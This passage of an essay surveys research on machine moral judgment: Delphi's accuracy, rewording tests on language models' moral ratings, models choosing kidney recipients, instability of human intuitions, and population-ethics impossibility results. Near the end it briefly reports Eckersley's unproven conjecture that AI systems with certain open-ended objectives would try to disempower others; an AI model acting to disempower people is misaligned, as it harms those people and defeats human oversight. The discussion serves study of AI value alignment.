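| throwing a meatball | it's rude |

### What the 92.8% measures

In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report that Delphi matched people's judgments on 92.8% of held-out Norm Bank items. For this figure, three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's written answers was plausible, and the majority decided. The raters accepted 91.2% of 1,000 answers about situations and 94.3% of 1,000 about statements, which average to 92.8%. Accepting an answer as plausible is easier than independently giving the same one, so the test is somewhat lenient.

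A stricter test checks whether Delphi gives a situation the same label as the Norm Bank. Delphi did so 80.4% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would score 40.6%. If "good" and "discretionary" count as the same answer, Delphi's accuracy rises to 93.5% and the baseline to 66.1%. About two-thirds of its errors were therefore confusions between acts that are good and acts that are merely allowed. Jiang and colleagues consider this boundary unclear, giving eating apples as an example. But Thomson relied on it when she argued that a bystander may refuse to sacrifice himself, although the sacrifice would be admirable.

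Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, using a smaller version of T5. With 0.1% of the Norm Bank, or about 1,700 examples, accuracy was 86.9%. The rest of the data raised it to 93.2%. They present this as evidence that the model learns quickly, which is true, but the result also indicates that most of the held-out items are easy. A model already trained on a large part of the web needs only a few examples to learn that people approve of helping friends and disapprove of stealing.

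The variety of the examples mattered more than their number. A model trained on the 7% of examples that had no added context, such as "speaking", reached 87.1%. Another, trained on a random 1% that included phrases such as "speaking loudly in a library", reached 89.7%. Examples in which a detail changes the judgment seem to improve a model more than additional examples of plain acts.

### Adding context to familiar acts

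To test Delphi beyond the Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations, starting with simple acts and then adding or changing details. Delphi's output for ignoring a friend's phone call was "it's rude", but it changed to "it's ok" if the user had just had a fight with the friend. Its output for mowing the lawn late at night was negative unless the person lived in the middle of nowhere.

When a detail made people's judgments more or less favourable, Delphi's output always moved in the same direction. It matched both the direction and the size of the change in 74.5% of cases. It labelled 88.7% of the individual situations correctly, a lower share than on the Norm Bank, since an output can move in the right direction and still have the wrong label. Delphi also outscored GPT-3 on this test, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the Norm Bank, but those comparisons are now only of historical interest.

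The result on direction is impressive, because a model that had only memorised verdicts on acts would have failed. Delphi had to account for the fact that an empty neighbourhood removes the objection to noise. But the Norm Bank also covers lawns, phone calls and libraries, and people already know why noise at night is wrong. The test shows that Delphi could combine familiar considerations in new ways. It provides much less evidence about situations that raise unfamiliar considerations, or about other populations. Delphi correctly classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. However, it gave its default answer, "normal", for eating with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.

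### Is Delphi a moral authority?

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) is a response to the first Delphi paper by a group of language researchers and social scientists. Its main objection applies to any program of this type. A moral judgment is a claim about how people ought to act, so a program that returns one for any situation is prescribing behavior, even if its makers only meant to describe opinion. As an example, the response cites an output advising against drinking coffee during pregnancy. Three of the Delphi paper's authors had marked this output as approximately correct, though medical researchers disagree on the question.

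The critics also reject averaging as a way to reach moral answers. In a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close. This worked because the ox had one weight, which anyone could check. Talat and colleagues think treating morality the same way is a category error. They point out that discrimination against Roma people has majority support in parts of Europe, so a model trained on public opinion there could reproduce it.

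This objection applies to Noothigattu and colleagues' hope that noise will cancel out. Other people's answers will probably outweigh the mistake of a visitor who clicks the wrong button or misreads a dilemma. But if most visitors share a prejudice against homeless people, averaging preserves it, and adding more visitors only makes the program's estimate of the prejudice more precise.

Disagreement is a further difficulty, because a program that gives one verdict per situation has to drop one side. Someone describing a society's moral opinions expects conflicts and can record them. Talat and colleagues argue that societies revise their morals through debate, which requires people who can give reasons and answer for their views. The crowdworkers could do that for their own judgments, but nobody can do it for a verdict that a network computes from all their judgments combined. The critics would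 rather make machines safe without giving them moral judgment, as engineers did with seat belts. Moor would call such machines implicit ethical agents.

Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts what particular participants would say. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing its judgments. They write that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions, and that theorists and society should debate whether a better successor could ever give moral advice. They also argue that learning from many people leaves less room for the researchers' own values than choosing principles does, but they accept that complete neutrality may be impossible.

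The reply is right about what Delphi learned to do, but how it is used matters as much as how it was trained. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues had another program write stories and used Delphi to pick the most morally positive of the candidate sentences. This is a normative use, because a prediction of approval was the reason for choosing a sentence. Delphi's outputs are also worded as moral judgments, such as "it's wrong", rather than as descriptions, such as "Most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this wrong".

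Jiang and colleagues trace the method behind their model, Delphi, to a procedure that Rawls outlined in 1951, in which a philosopher would collect many people's judgments on many cases and look for patterns. They say Delphi covers only this half of reflective equilibrium, and they later tested versions with corrective data and explicit rules.

### Small changes in wording

General-purpose language models have since learned moral opinions from ordinary text, without a special dataset of moral judgments. In 2023, a group led by the psychologist Danica Dillion compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Some researchers took this to mean that language models could stand in for human participants.

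In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the match depended on familiar wording, since the scenarios came from published studies. They changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios, sometimes only a single letter, to alter the meaning while keeping the text similar. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions ten times, after receiving the same instructions and some sample ratings. The instructions warned that some behaviours might seem bizarre and that the odd words were not mistakes.

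| Original | Change | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| cut off an elder's beard to shame him | "shave" for "shame" | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "rightfully" for "wrongfully" | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| took a shortcut during a marathon in order to win | "ran" for "took a shortcut" | −2.51 → +1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
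| set traps to kill stray cats | "rats" for "stray cats" | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

So GPT-4o-mini gave running in a marathon nearly the lowest possible rating. The next table compares all four models with people. Its last column gives the average change in rating between the two versions of a scenario, regardless of direction.

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
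|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1 70B trained to predict human behaviour, using about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. It handled these changes of meaning no better than the original Llama, so the data from other experiments didn't help.

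People disagreed more about the reworded scenarios, some of which are strange. One involves a man who prevents his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens. But nearly 190 people rated each version, so the averages are fairly precise, and random error in the human ratings can't explain such a large drop. An average near zero can hide a split, which is a better reason for caution. The average rating for paying off debts before buying food for one's children was −0.32, but individual ratings varied widely. A model whose rating differs from this average may still match many of the participants.

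Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to similar text but not to similar meanings. This fits the two GPT models, whose ratings hardly changed. But Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed more than half as much as people's did, which could not have happened if the models were responding only to the surface of the text. Delphi's results also count against a general rule, because adding a single phrase often changed its output. The experiment more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that near-perfect agreement on one set of scenarios did not predict agreement on slightly different ones.

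All four models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and current models may well distinguish "shave" from "shame". But that doesn't guarantee that they will agree more closely with people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study by an international group of researchers, which found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at imitating people, and that the effect grows with each generation of models. The study covers human behaviour in general, so moral judgments could be an exception.

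### Who gets the kidney?

Rewording tests whether a model registers a change in the facts, but a model can get the facts right and still weigh them differently from people. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who Gets the Kidney?* by giving nine language models choices that people had already made in earlier studies. In each choice, two patients need the only available kidney, and the respondent sees a few facts about each patient. The researchers presented the work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, according to Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026). The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and newer models have since overtaken all five.

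In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents. Nine of the 14 choices varied only one attribute, and the other five involved trade-offs. Each model made every choice 60 times. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. People also favoured patients with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer. Some models matched people's choices when only dependents varied, but not when age or drinking varied too.

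The second experiment used eight patient profiles, which combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). The researchers compared 30 runs of each model with the choices of 289 people, who judged all 28 possible pairs. Everyone agreed on the best two and worst two profiles. Among the middle four, people gave more importance to age than to drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two of the Gemini models reproduced the human order exactly.

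When choosing which patient should get a kidney, several models based every decision on one attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People usually preferred the younger patient too, but could switch to the older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer. The models' choices amount to a strict ranking of considerations, which Baum and colleagues recommended for a care robot. Neither the ethicists' verdicts in MedEthEx nor the public's choices about kidneys fit such a ranking.

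When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90% of people typically made the same choice, and the models agreed with them. The largest disagreements between models and people came in a third set of choices, which earlier researchers had designed to divide opinion. In this set, most models repeatedly went against the human majority. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less weight to time on the waiting list and obesity. In many models, neither child dependents nor drinking habits could outweigh a record of serious crime, although for people they sometimes did.

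### Indecision and disagreement

People also disagreed with one another more than the models varied between runs. Over the 14 choices in the first experiment, 17.31% of people's answers went against the most common choice. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it throughout the set of choices, while the models almost never did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so far less than people. Other wordings, such as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference overall.

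Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model's answers should reflect the range of opinion among the people it serves, because a hospital would use a single system for all its patients. They are answering the objection that it may be unfair to compare many runs of one model with many different people, since one person asked the same question 60 times would also repeat themselves. But consistency requires the same verdict for the same case. A model that gave the kidney to one patient on 83% of runs and to the other on 17% would imitate the public's disagreement by treating identical patients differently. It could be consistent and still reflect the range of opinion by always giving the same verdict and reporting that 17% of people disagree.

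It is also unclear whether a model should copy human indecision. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, told Fetzer that people may flip a coin "because they don't want to accept agency". If so, some people flip a coin to avoid responsibility, and their flips are weak evidence of how close the choice is.

The researchers tried to bring four smaller models closer to human choices. They took 40 choices from each of 132 people, trained the models on the first 30 and tested them on the last ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy, or from 45% to 66% when people could flip a coin. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, scored 78% and 64%. The 14-billion-parameter language model therefore had no clear advantage over a very simple method on unseen cases with three known attributes. Neither method could come close to 100%, because people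 disagree and any single prediction will be wrong for some of them.

After training, the models flipped a coin roughly as often as people did, but they hadn't learned what makes people undecided. More than 60% of their coin flips were on choices where the person had decided, and they missed more than 75% of the choices where the person had flipped.

### From held-out items to new kinds of case

Held-out items come from the same source as the training data, so Delphi's 92.8% is a good estimate of how it would do on another thousand phrases about everyday life, rated by similar crowdworkers. Talat and colleagues say that even a very good model of such data can only mimic the population that supplied the data. Such a model can still make useful predictions, because mimicking a population includes anticipating judgments its members haven't made yet, as Delphi did with the 259 composed situations.

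A single accuracy figure also depends on the mix of cases. If 95 of every 100 test items are easy, a model can fail all the hard ones and still score 95%. The kidney models did well when one patient was better in every respect and badly when the choice was controversial, and an average over both would have hidden the difference. Collections of everyday judgments probably contain few hard cases, though those are the cases where people might want a moral model's help.

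Held-out items can't separate features that always occur together, such as using a person and pushing a person in the trolley cases. Ordinary text creates this problem on a larger scale, because descriptions of cutting off an elder's beard usually also describe humiliation. A tester can separate the features by changing one of them and asking people again. Schröder and colleagues found failures that much larger comparisons had missed, with only 30 scenarios and a few hundred participants. But the tester has to think of the right change, and the result depends on the quality of the new human judgments.

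When people have no settled judgment about a case, there is nothing to compare a model's verdict with. Suppose surgeons could divide a donated kidney between two patients, giving each a few years instead of giving one patient many. Models trained on people's existing choices about who gets a kidney could agree on all of those choices and still disagree about whether to divide it. Their scores on held-out choices would be equal, so the scores couldn't show which model to trust.

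## Can one consistent model keep all our moral intuitions?

When a builder's models disagree about dividing a kidney, collecting more judgments can settle the question only if the judgments are compatible. They may clash because one person answers the same question differently on different days, because people disagree with one another, or because one person firmly holds judgments that contradict each other. More data helps with unstable answers, and a builder can deal with disagreement between people by choosing whose judgments to model. Neither remedy works when one person's firm judgments contradict each other, because any consistent model must reject at least one of them.

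### Unstable answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their minds about who should get a kidney. Two groups, of 30 and 82 people, compared pairs of imaginary patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, each time in a new layout. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people in the larger group gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on average. On controversial pairs, participants departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time. The highest possible rate is 50%, because a person's usual answer is the one they give most often. Slips explain little of the change, because the larger study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

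In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also trained simple models to predict the choices, and the models made more errors for people with unstable answers.

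Some participants seemed to use fewer features in later sessions, while others varied without a clear trend. Someone who stops considering a patient's drinking may have decided that it doesn't matter, or may just be tired and hurrying to finish. A model should adopt the change only in the first case, but a record of choices doesn't show which case it is. Keswani and colleagues leave open whether a model should match the earlier preference, the later one or neither.

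### Order effects

The order in which people see the cases is one known cause of unstable moral intuitions. The first experiments on such irrelevant influences mostly used people without philosophical training. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, some philosophers replied that experts' intuitions might be more reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups.

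Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions that would protect experts. Their *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes a test of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two cases in random order: the switch case and either a version of the footbridge push or a variant in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

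| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The rating of the switch case was on the good side of the midpoint when people saw it first, but on the bad side when they saw the push first. Seeing the push first also raised the share of people who rated the two cases the same from 24% to 45%. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share giving equal ratings rose from 26% to 56%.

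Half the participants were told to reflect and to consider variants of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem.

Wording affected answers even more than order did. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In this and a similar nuclear scenario, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would "be saved", and 79% chose it when they gave the number who would "die".

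Builders might hope that principles are steadier than judgments about cases, and the evidence that order changes people's principles is weak. The doctrine of double effect says that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed it if they had seen the switch case first, but only 46% did if they had seen the push case first. The later experiment did not replicate this difference, as the figures were 59% and 62% respectively.

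An order effect is not necessarily a mistake, since seeing the push first might draw attention to the victim in the switch case. But 77% of the philosophers already knew about trolley problems and double effect, so most of them should have learned little from the first case. A builder can limit the effect by randomising the order and averaging the answers. This gives a consistent rating for the switch case, but the rating is close to the midpoint and gives a bystander very little guidance.

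### Disagreement, and who is acting

A model can't match everyone's judgments when people disagree, but each person's judgments may still be consistent. Noothigattu and colleagues handled disagreement by modelling each voter and then averaging. A builder who has decided whose judgments to use still has to decide what those people should judge.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults a version of the switch case in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. Each participant read one of four descriptions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it. For one description, the questions were about programming a robot to divert the train.

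| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot "programmed by the company's engineers" | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot alike, since the 5.6-point gap on "should" could be chance (p = 0.143). But fewer people thought the engineers should program the robot to divert the train than thought the robot should divert it, a gap of 13.4 points (p = 0.001). The other differences between the engineers and the robot or the repairman are borderline (p = 0.050 to 0.058).

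Chen and Xie suggest that people hold programmers to stricter standards because programmers decide in advance, with time to reflect. If that difference is morally relevant, the verdicts on the robot and the engineers are consistent. Even then, the robot does what the engineers program it to do, so no design can satisfy someone who thinks that the robot should divert the train and that the engineers should not program it to. Each participant saw only one description, so the survey can't show how many people hold both views.

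Mentioning the engineers also lowered approval of the robot, by 10.4 points on "should" (p = 0.008). Every robot has programmers, so the two descriptions of the robot differ mainly in what they make people think of. This resembles the effect of describing deaths instead of lives saved, and a model should probably not treat the difference as a moral one.

### Three judgments that form a circle

The best-studied contradictions among firm moral judgments come from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose a number measures each person's welfare, meaning how well their whole life goes. A positive number means the life is worth living, and 0 is neutral. The three populations below differ only in size and welfare.

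| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 80 | 8,000 | 80 |
| A+ | the same 100 people at 82, and 100 others at 10 | 9,200 | 46 |
| B | the same 200 people as in A+, all at 50 | 10,000 | 50 |

Many people find each of these judgments convincing:

- A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains and the additional people have lives worth living.
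- B is better than A+, because the same people exist, welfare is equal, and both the total and the average are higher.
- A is better than B, because everyone in A has a much better life than anyone in B.

"Better than" seems to be transitive, meaning that if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, then *x* is better than *z*. Since B is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, it follows that B is better than A. But A is supposed to be better than B, so the three judgments and transitivity can't all be true.

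This argument is a variant of the mere addition paradox, which the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Some readers may accept that B is better than A, since 50 is still a good life. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) uses more extreme numbers. It starts with a million people at 100, raises them to 101 while adding 99 million people at 1, and then puts all 100 million at 3. By the same reasoning, the last population is better than the first. The general result, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, is that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

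Ranking A+ above A puts total welfare ahead of average welfare, while ranking A above B does the opposite. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) report experiments with 5,776 participants altogether, in which people preferred populations with higher total welfare and also populations with higher average welfare. Participants thought it good to create happy people, which supports ranking A+ above A. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for higher totals.

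Majority support for each judgment would not prove that any individual holds all three. Suppose a third of people rank the populations B, A+, A from best to worst, another third rank them A, B, A+, and the rest rank them A+, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds of people accept each of the three judgments, so a model that learned the majority's answer for each pair would end up with inconsistent judgments.

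Such a model can reproduce all three judgments as long as nobody asks it to pick the best population. If it compares two populations and then compares the winner with the third, it always picks the third, so it has an order effect of its own. For example, starting with A and A+, it picks A+ and then B, but starting with A and B, it picks A and then A+.

### What each way out gives up

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* listed eight ways of dealing with the problem, including new ways of adding up welfare and accepting that no satisfactory theory exists. For the three populations here, the options are these:

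| Way out | Intuition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Deny that A+ is better than A | Benefiting everyone and adding people with worthwhile lives is an improvement |
| Deny that B is better than A+ | For the same people, more welfare and more equality is an improvement |
| Deny that A is better than B | A smaller population with excellent lives can be better than a larger one with much poorer lives |
| Deny transitivity | If B beats A+ and A+ beats A, then B beats A |
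| Leave some pairs unranked | At least two of the three judgments are definitely true |

A person who ranks populations by average welfare denies that A+ is better than A. Caviola and colleagues explain that this ranking also implies that adding another miserable person to a world of ten miserable people can improve it, if the newcomer is slightly less miserable than the rest. Their participants tended to accept this strange result.

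Another idea is to count only the people who exist in A. Huemer points out that this gives no reason to reject A+, because those people gain in the move from A to A+. It does remove the reason for preferring B to A+, since the original people's welfare would fall from 82 to 50. But it ignores the other 100 people, whose welfare would rise from 10 to 50.

Denying transitivity keeps all three judgments but makes it hard to act on them. Huemer repeats a standard objection, the money pump. Someone who has A and prefers A+ will pay a little to swap, then pay again to swap A+ for B, and again to swap B for A. They end up with A again, but less money. The argument assumes that a rational person always chooses the better of two options, and Huemer notes that some philosophers question this.

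Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, so he would deny that A is better than B. He thinks there is more reason to revise an intuition if it conflicts with other firm intuitions, if a bias could explain it, or if several independent arguments count against it. It also matters whether other intuitions or a good theory support it, and whether there is a natural explanation for the opposite view. He suspects that several biases contribute to the intuition that A is better. For example, people may imagine living in each population and choose the one they would enjoy more, and they can't properly imagine very large numbers.

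Difficulty grasping large numbers can't explain why someone prefers A to B, since 100 and 200 are easy to grasp. A person who accepts B will also find it hard to reject further steps of the same kind. Suppose the welfare of B's 200 people rises from 50 to 52 and 200 others are added at 5. Equalising then leads to 400 people at 29. Repeating these steps brings each person's welfare close to zero.

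### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion removes the contradiction among A, A+ and B, but not every contradiction of this kind. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no ranking of populations meets all five of the following conditions, and none of them requires avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Informally, they are:

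- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- **Non-extreme priority:** giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for a slight loss to one person.
- **Non-elitism:** a slight loss to one well-off person is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
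- **Weak non-sadism:** there is some amount of suffering so bad that adding it is never better than adding people with lives worth living.
- **Weak quality addition:** adding some group with excellent lives is at least as good as adding some group in terrible suffering together with any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Ranking populations by total welfare, as Huemer's argument suggests, violates the last condition. A hundred people with a welfare of 80 each have a total of 8,000. A hundred people at −80 and 16,001 people at 1 have a total of 8,001, so the second population ranks higher. Enough lives at 1 will always reverse the ranking, however large the excellent group and however terrible the suffering.

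The theorem allows rankings with gaps but assumes transitivity. It also assumes that a finite series of slight losses leads from an excellent life to a terrible one. Someone who denies this can avoid the theorem's conclusion, but must then accept that some difference in welfare counts for more than any number of smaller ones.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) claim more broadly, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, that every consistent set of moral principles seems to have repugnant implications. One of their examples is a theory that forbids breaking a promise to meet for lunch, even to save the victim of a car crash. They generalise from theories that philosophers have already tried, so a better theory could refute their claim. Arrhenius's proof also covers theories that nobody has thought of yet, but only if they rank populations. A program that chooses between two existing patients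 could be consistent without his conditions ever applying to it.

### Eckersley on AI objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applied results of this kind to AI. Many AI systems have an objective function, which gives each outcome a score to maximise. Scores are numbers, so they rank every pair of outcomes, and the ranking is always transitive. An objective function that covers populations must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. Learning the scores from people's judgments doesn't avoid this, because those people have the same conflicting intuitions.

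Today's systems don't decide how many people will exist, and Eckersley accepts that the stakes are lower for now, but he argues that similar conflicts already arise in bureaucracies and decision-support systems. For example, a system that allocates doctors' time makes trade-offs between patients' lifespans, quality of life and fertility. He concludes that AI systems should not use complete rankings as objectives in high-stakes work, and that there should always be some cases where they are uncertain about the best action. He describes two ways to build in this uncertainty.

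One way is to leave some pairs of populations unranked. Eckersley proved that leaving just one pair unranked is never enough. If a model definitely ranks B above A+ and A+ above A, it must also rank B above A by transitivity. It could instead rank B above A+ and leave A unranked against both. This still violates conditions like Arrhenius's, which require one population to be *at least as good as* another, but less seriously than ranking the two in the wrong order would.

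The other way is to give each ranking a probability. Every complete ranking of A, A+ and B violates at least one of the three judgments, so the judgments' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. For a circle of *n* comparisons, at least one must be 1/*n* or more.

A model can reach this minimum by giving a probability of one third to each of three rankings, listed from best to worst: B > A+ > A, A > B > A+, and A+ > A > B. Each of the three judgments is then two-thirds likely to be true. But if the model compares two options at a time and always picks the one more likely to be better, it prefers B to A+, A+ to A, and A to B, which is the same cycle as before. It needs a rule for choosing among all three options at once, and picking the one most likely to be best doesn't settle the choice here because all three are equally likely.

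Eckersley also conjectured that powerful AI systems whose objectives are certain and open-ended would almost always try to disempower others, while systems with uncertain objectives would try to disempower only those who threatened a wide range of objectives. He offered no proof of either conjecture.

### Particularism

Other philosophers question whether consistency requires principles. Jonathan Dancy defends particularism in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). On this view, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, borrowing a book normally gives a person a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. Dancy does not think good moral judgment depends on principles that list such exceptions in advance.

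He accepts that two cases alike in every respect must get the same verdict, so a particularist model could be consistent. A trained network might suit particularism better than a list of rules would. Delphi, for instance, judged killing a bear to save a child differently from killing a bear to please a child, although nobody had written a rule about bears.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against particularism in 2000 that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples, and could not apply them to new cases if right acts had no pattern in common. The same objection applies to a moral model, which can predict unseen judgments only if they have something in common with those it has learned. A particularist can reply that experience with past cases improves judgment without settling the next case. That may be true of people, but it gives someone building a model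 little to test.

Particularism also does not easily avoid the circle in population ethics, because the contradiction requires only transitivity and three verdicts on particular pairs. A particularist could reject transitivity by saying that the inequality in A+ counts against it when it is compared with B, but not when it is compared with A, since the worse-off people would otherwise not exist. This explains the three judgments coherently, but anyone who acts on them pair by pair is still open to the money pump.

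### Dilemmas with no single right verdict

Some philosophers hold that a person can face two real obligations and be unable to meet both. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who depended on him, and leaving to fight. If he ought to do each, a model that returns a single verdict omits one of his obligations.

Two conflicting obligations lead to a contradiction only if we also assume that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody ought to do the impossible. Bernard Williams rejected the first assumption in 1965. In 1980 Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that principles are consistent if there are possible circumstances in which people can obey them all. She compared them to the rules of a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red ace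 meets a black two, but players can finish a game without this happening.

Defenders of real dilemmas point to the guilt or regret that people feel whichever option they choose. Ross's theory can explain some of this without a dilemma. Someone who breaks a promise to save a life does the right thing, but the promise still counts, so they owe an apology. The theory has more difficulty when neither duty is stronger, as when a parent can save only one of two children. Critics answer that the parent's duty is simply to save one of them, and either choice fulfils it.

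In Chen and Xie's survey, 89 people said that diverting the train was impermissible and also that the agent should do it. Some of them may have thought that the act was wrong and still had to be done, while others may have taken "permissible" to mean "allowed by the company". We can't tell which from their answers to the two questions, so a builder who deletes these answers as errors may be deleting real moral intuitions.

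### What the model could return

A model could return a set of permissible acts instead of a single one. Suppose it ranks B above A+ and leaves A unranked against both. It permits either A or B, because it ranks nothing above them. This is consistent, but a series of permitted choices can lead to a worse option. A planner who starts with B may switch to A, because the model doesn't rank A lower, and later to A+ for the same reason, even though the model ranks A+ below B. To prevent this, the model would have to keep a record of the options the planner has already given up.

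Probabilities contain more information, but users need to know what they measure. "70% permissible" could mean that 70% of people would permit the act, that one person would permit it 70% of the time, or that the act is 70% likely to *be* permissible. Surveys can check the first meaning, and asking the same person repeatedly can check the second. The third also depends on how the model weighs conflicting intuitions, which no survey can settle.

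The model could also abstain. The Andersons recommended that machines not act where ethicists disagree. Eckersley suggests that the system take the action most likely to be best if it leads the next one by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. A wide margin makes the model safer but less useful, since it will abstain on most of the hard cases people wanted help with. Doing nothing also has consequences when a train is moving or a donated kidney is deteriorating. And if the supervisor shares the intuitions about A, A+ and B, asking about one pair at a time will reproduce the circle.

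## When several models fit the same intuitions, which should decide a new case?

A builder who rejects enough intuitions to remove the contradictions can find a consistent model that fits the rest. But many other models will also fit those intuitions, and some will give the opposite verdict on the next case.

### Why known cases never single out one model

For any model that matches every judgment collected so far, and any case that nobody has judged, a second model could give the opposite verdict in that case and agree with the first everywhere else. Both models would fit the known judgments. MedEthEx, for example, learned from four of its 18 possible cases. Each of the other 14 has two possible verdicts, so 2¹⁴, or 16,384, complete sets of verdicts agree with the ethicists on the training cases.

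Most of these sets look absurd because they treat similar patients differently for no apparent reason. But they can be consistent, because any two of the 18 cases differ in autonomy, harm or benefit. Someone has to decide which of those differences can change the verdict, because the four judgments don't determine this.

The same problem arises with numbers. Suppose a woman thinks that a hospital may delay its routine operations by one hour to save one life, two hours to save two and three hours to save three. If *x* is the number of lives and *y* the number of hours, *y* = *x* fits her judgments. So does

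*y* = *x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

for any value of *c*, because the added term is zero when *x* is 1, 2 or 3. If *c* is 0, the hospital may delay operations by four hours to save four lives. If *c* is 1, it may delay them by ten.

Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it leaves the choice between rival theories open. In *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, Baumann applies the idea to ethics and considers a stronger version, in which even all possible judgments about particular cases would leave the choice open. For example, consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can agree with Thomson about the footbridge. They can hold that, from the bystander's point of view, an outcome in which the bystander has pushed a man to his death is worse than one in which five people die. In the chapter *Going Algorithmic*, Baumann quotes the philosopher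 Douglas Portmore's general thesis that every remotely plausible rival to consequentialism has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts.

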